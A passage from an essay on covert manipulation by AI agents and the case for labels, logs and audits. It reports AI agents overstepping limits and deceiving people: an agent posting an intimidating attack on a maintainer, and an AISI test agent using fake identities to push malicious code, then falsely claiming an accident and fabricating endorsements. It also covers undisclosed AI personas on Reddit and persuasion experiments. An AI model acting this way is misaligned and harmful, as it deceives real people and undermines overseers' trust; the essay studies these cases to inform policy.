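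The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. By this account, the operator had supervised the agent very little and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's standing instructions were to have strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be "an asshole". They contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

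Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an AI. He bases the first figure partly on how fast the long posts appeared, during 59 hours of continuous activity. But he has no record of what the agent did outside GitHub, the site where developers share code. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything. A full log from the harness could help settle the question, but it would come from the operator.

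The post was mostly open intimidation, not covert manipulation. Anyone could read it, its purpose was plain, and the account showed signs of belonging to an AI. The operator stayed hidden, but the pressure on Shambaugh didn't depend on that. An AI label would have helped him very little, but the operator's name would have given him someone to hold responsible.

#### The UK institute's 122 runs

A later case fits the definition much better. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times, using seven models on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations in ways the test did not allow.

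| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, but that figure doesn't measure how often it manipulated people. Most of the out-of-bounds actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and some of the others didn't involve deceiving a person. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

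In the main effort, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The Record reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote its code history, claimed to have included the malicious part by accident and arranged more fake endorsements. SC Media reports that it also tried to discredit that user from a separate account. The endorsements could work only if the maintainer believed they came from different people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

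Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. This matters for judging the model's tendencies, but the maintainer was dealing with invented people in either case.

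The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. If the agent had not used Tor, they might have noticed much later. The public account comes almost entirely from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. The institute plans an independent review with METR.

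### When people run a hidden campaign

The best-documented hidden campaign was a scientific experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written arguments without disclosure on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, a model acting as judge picked the best, and the system published it after a random delay. In one version, other models first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person. The researchers who ran the system told the forum's moderators that they had checked every comment for harm. People designed and supervised this campaign, and the software had much less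 freedom than the agents in AISI's tests.

Many of the comments claimed invented identities or experiences. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. They found a first-person claim to an identity or experience in 42.9% of them, and every such claim was false because software had written it. A language model labelled the comments, but the researchers checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. They also found that the comments claimed authority more often than people on the forum do, but this is less certain because the figures for people came from earlier studies rather than the same discussions.

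The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments, with the personalised version doing best at a success rate of 18%. It adds that the forum's users did not notice. A comment succeeded if the original poster awarded it a "delta", the forum's sign of a changed opinion. People may also award one out of politeness, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish after the protests, so the 18% comes from a preliminary draft.

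Article 5 would probably not have covered the experiment. Most of it took place before the ban applied, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. One of the topics discussed was Costco's chicken, and it would also be hard to show that a changed opinion about that caused significant harm.

Less scrupulous operators don't publish their methods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of attempts to mass-produce comments and fake personas, though some of these attempts attracted little attention. These reports cover campaigns that somebody detected, so they may be poor evidence about the ones that worked.

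It can also be hard to tell a campaign from the independent behaviour of many agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four accounts, about 0.02% of users, wrote 131,399 of the site's 405,707 comments. They commented on the same posts in rapid succession, and the study concludes that one person controlled all four. Treating those comments as evidence of how agents behave on their own would have been misleading.

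### How persuasive AI can be

Unlike these cases, Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments with 6,923 people measured how well AI persuades under controlled conditions. In the first three, participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

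| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the partner had made things up.

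In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. They could no longer detect any effect on donations.

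The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so these results measure ability and don't show that an agent would try to persuade anyone without being asked. The models also used mostly ordinary argument. Participants had agreed to a conversation and typically gave it 14 minutes of attention, which a stranger's agent could not count on. Skill at arguing about policy may not carry over to other kinds of influence. In AISI's test, the agent used invented supporters and did not convince its target.

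### What surveys have asked

Surveys find much concern about AI, but their questions are often about something other than hidden influence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey in the United States, found more concern than excitement and little trust. In a later Quinnipiac poll, from autumn, 73% were concerned about human survival, while 52% most feared human misuse of AI and 33% most feared AI acting by itself.

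People can be very afraid of AI without treating it as an urgent issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

A public relations firm commissioned a UK poll that dealt more directly with how agents behave. It found that 22% of respondents worried that an agent might contact someone without their knowledge. This is a worry about what one's own agent might do, and it could reflect a fear of embarrassment, a leak of private information or an unwanted purchase. It doesn't cover the concerns of the person who receives the message, who would be the target of any manipulation.

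None of these figures measures fear of covert manipulation. Someone may fear human extinction without caring much about fake accounts on a forum, or the other way round. A poll could ask people whether they worry that an AI will try to change their minds without telling them, and what they would want to know if it did. Without such a poll, the 73% figure is weak support for a rule about logs or labels.

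### From concern to a case for transparency

The argument from covert manipulation to the measures in earlier sections has four premises:

1. Hidden influence wrongs people.
2. AI agents can exert it.
3. The people they target can't detect it alone.
4. Logs, identification and audits would expose it.

If all four are true, there is a good case for requiring those measures, provided they don't cost too much in money or privacy.

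#### The wrong and the harm

The dispute over the Zurich experiment was largely about the first premise. The university defended publication, arguing that the project produced important insights and that the risks to participants were minimal. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without asking them. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, because someone can be wronged without being harmed. Someone persuaded by a false story of abuse has lost the chance to judge the story for what it is, even if their new opinion is better.

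The premise is too broad, though. People often keep their motives to themselves, and a shop assistant who smiles in order to sell a coat wrongs nobody. Hiding a fact seems worse the more it would have mattered to the person's decision. A sensible rule would cover a concealed sponsor or an invented witness, but not the shop assistant's smile.

The researchers also argued that disclosing the AI would have made their study unfeasible, which may well be true. But *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), partly funded by the same university, found that a bot could widen a debate even when people knew it was an AI. Widening a debate is different from changing someone's opinion, but the result shows that some of the benefits remain when the AI is disclosed.

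#### What agents do and what targets notice

The second premise is well supported as a claim about ability. AISI's case also shows that at least one agent has used false identities against a real person without being told to. Nobody knows how common this is. The test allowed open internet access, had no cyber filters and set a task that sometimes looked impossible. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

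The evidence on detection is mixed. Users of the Reddit forum apparently noticed nothing for four months, but a GitHub user and a maintainer both detected the deception by AISI's agent. Their task was easier because they could inspect the malicious code, whereas the Reddit users could not check a made-up childhood. Cases that somebody detected are also more likely to appear in the evidence.

What people fail to detect also varies. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, almost everyone recognised that they were talking to a chatbot, with or without a label, so a rule requiring disclosure of only the source would have given them no new information. But people who saw a notice revealing the chatbot's purpose were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them.

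#### Finding the purpose in a log

A log entry shows what an agent sent, but it may not show why. An agent deceptively endorsing its own code could produce the entry "Posted comment: tested this, works well", and so could an honest reviewer's agent. An auditor can detect the deception only by connecting this entry with earlier ones in which the agent created the account, wrote the code and received its task.

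AISI could make those connections because it had the complete transcripts, including the agent's reasoning. According to The Record, AISI's summary of that reasoning shows that the agent timed its endorsements to look like independent feedback. Investigators can't count on such unusually direct evidence of purpose, because models may write less reasoning or leave out what matters.

When people order an agent to manipulate others, the purpose is often written in the operator's instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot's prompt included the position it should argue for and an instruction not to reveal its goal. An auditor with that prompt would not need to infer the goal from the chatbot's messages. A log meant to expose manipulation should therefore include the operator's instructions and the accounts the agent used, as well as its messages.

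The target will rarely see any of this. The maintainer in AISI's case could see several GitHub accounts but not the agent behind them. AISI later worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted. On Reddit, the researchers told the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. By then, some people had spent months believing they had talked to a trauma counsellor. A log protects the target only if someone else reads it and warns them, whereas an identifier can arrive with the message.

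#### Operators who won't cooperate

The objection about hostile operators is harder to answer. Someone running a secret campaign won't attach an honest identifier or hand over a log. A company that hosts a model can partly make up for this by searching its own records for campaigns. But Rathbun's operator spread the work over several companies, for whatever reason, and a hostile operator could do the same. One of the models in the Zurich experiment was Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring its use.

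Online platforms can also use public traces as evidence. The Moltbook study linked the four accounts through traces such as the order and timing of their comments, without help from the person who ran them. This method works best against crude campaigns. An operator who runs a few accounts and spaces out their comments at random, as in the Zurich experiment, would be much harder to catch.

However, many operators fall between the honest and the criminal. A political party, a charity or a shop may be willing to obey a disclosure rule but unwilling to disclose without one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned about the chatbot's purpose thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. An organisation that discloses voluntarily therefore faces disapproval that its silent competitors avoid. A legal duty would remove much of that disadvantage,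 even if criminals ignored it.

#### Whether telling people changes anything

Requiring AI labels would be less useful if the labels made no difference to people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested how labels affect persuasion by showing 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, others were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

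Rauchfleisch and Jungherr went further by also revealing the purpose. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the on-screen notice differed.

| Notice | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

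Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. Statistical tests ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the shift roughly in half. By the test suggested earlier, about half of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on concealment. That may be an overestimate, because the notice also quoted the instruction to hide the goal, which could put people off more than the goal itself.

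The experiment tested only one model, on issues where chatbots had already proved persuasive. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, while in ordinary life many would close the window. If such notices became common, people might stop reading them, as they do with permission requests. Still, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires only that people be informed they are dealing with an AI, and the result is a good reason to doubt that this notice does much to counter persuasion by chatbots.

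Labels could matter more on a forum. A claim like "as a survivor, I can tell you" loses its force once readers know that no survivor exists, whereas the quality of an argument about tax policy doesn't depend on who wrote it. Neither experiment tested invented identities, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results don't settle whether labels help where people can't otherwise tell who wrote something.

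A notice can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce persuasion. Someone who knows who is speaking and why, and is still convinced by the argument, has not been covertly manipulated, so the 6.3 points that remained after the fuller notice may be ordinary persuasion.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to choose its audience, explain how. They acknowledge that deployers could misstate their purpose and want disclosures that auditors can check. Logs help most here because an auditor could compare the purpose on the screen with the instructions in the log, although a dishonest deployer might keep a false log too.

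A notice of this kind would not have helped the maintainer in AISI's case, because the agent was told to solve a cybersecurity challenge, not to persuade anyone. When an agent itself chooses deception as a means, its operator has no such purpose to disclose. The deployer has to catch the behaviour during the run, for example by having the harness block the creation of accounts under invented names. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

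### How much weight public concern should carry

Public concern is poor evidence of how dangerous agents are. Most poll respondents have no special knowledge of how often agents deceive people, and even experts have little data on it. If a rule's only justification is preventing harm, lawmakers should look at incidents and experiments before they look at polls.

Public concern matters more when the question is what people are entitled to know. If most people want to know who is behind a message that tries to change their mind, an expert can't prove them wrong by showing that the message did no harm. Their preference would matter in its own right, though lawmakers would still have to weigh it against cost and privacy. The polls described here don't show that most people have this preference, but it seems likely.

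The proposed measures are poorly matched to the fears that people do report. More people in the autumn poll feared human misuse most, but voluntary identifiers and logs are weakest against it because the worst operators won't use them. Logs and live monitoring are better suited to an AI acting by itself, if it is inside a company that keeps and reads the records. Chatbot labels and an address for complaints do little to reduce threats to human survival, so a politician who offered them as an answer to the 73% would be promising too much.

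Covert manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust what they read. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A labelling rule could restore some of that trust, but platforms would also have to look for unlabelled agents. If only honest operators comply, readers may assume that every unlabelled account belongs to a person, which would make it easier for dishonest operators to deceive them.

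The evidence best supports a fairly narrow rule. When an organisation uses an agent to change people's opinions or decisions, it should tell them that an AI is writing, for whom and why, and keep the agent's instructions so that an auditor can check that this notice is accurate. Karl's payment reminder would need only one extra line, saying that an AI wrote it, because it already names the company and its purpose is obvious.
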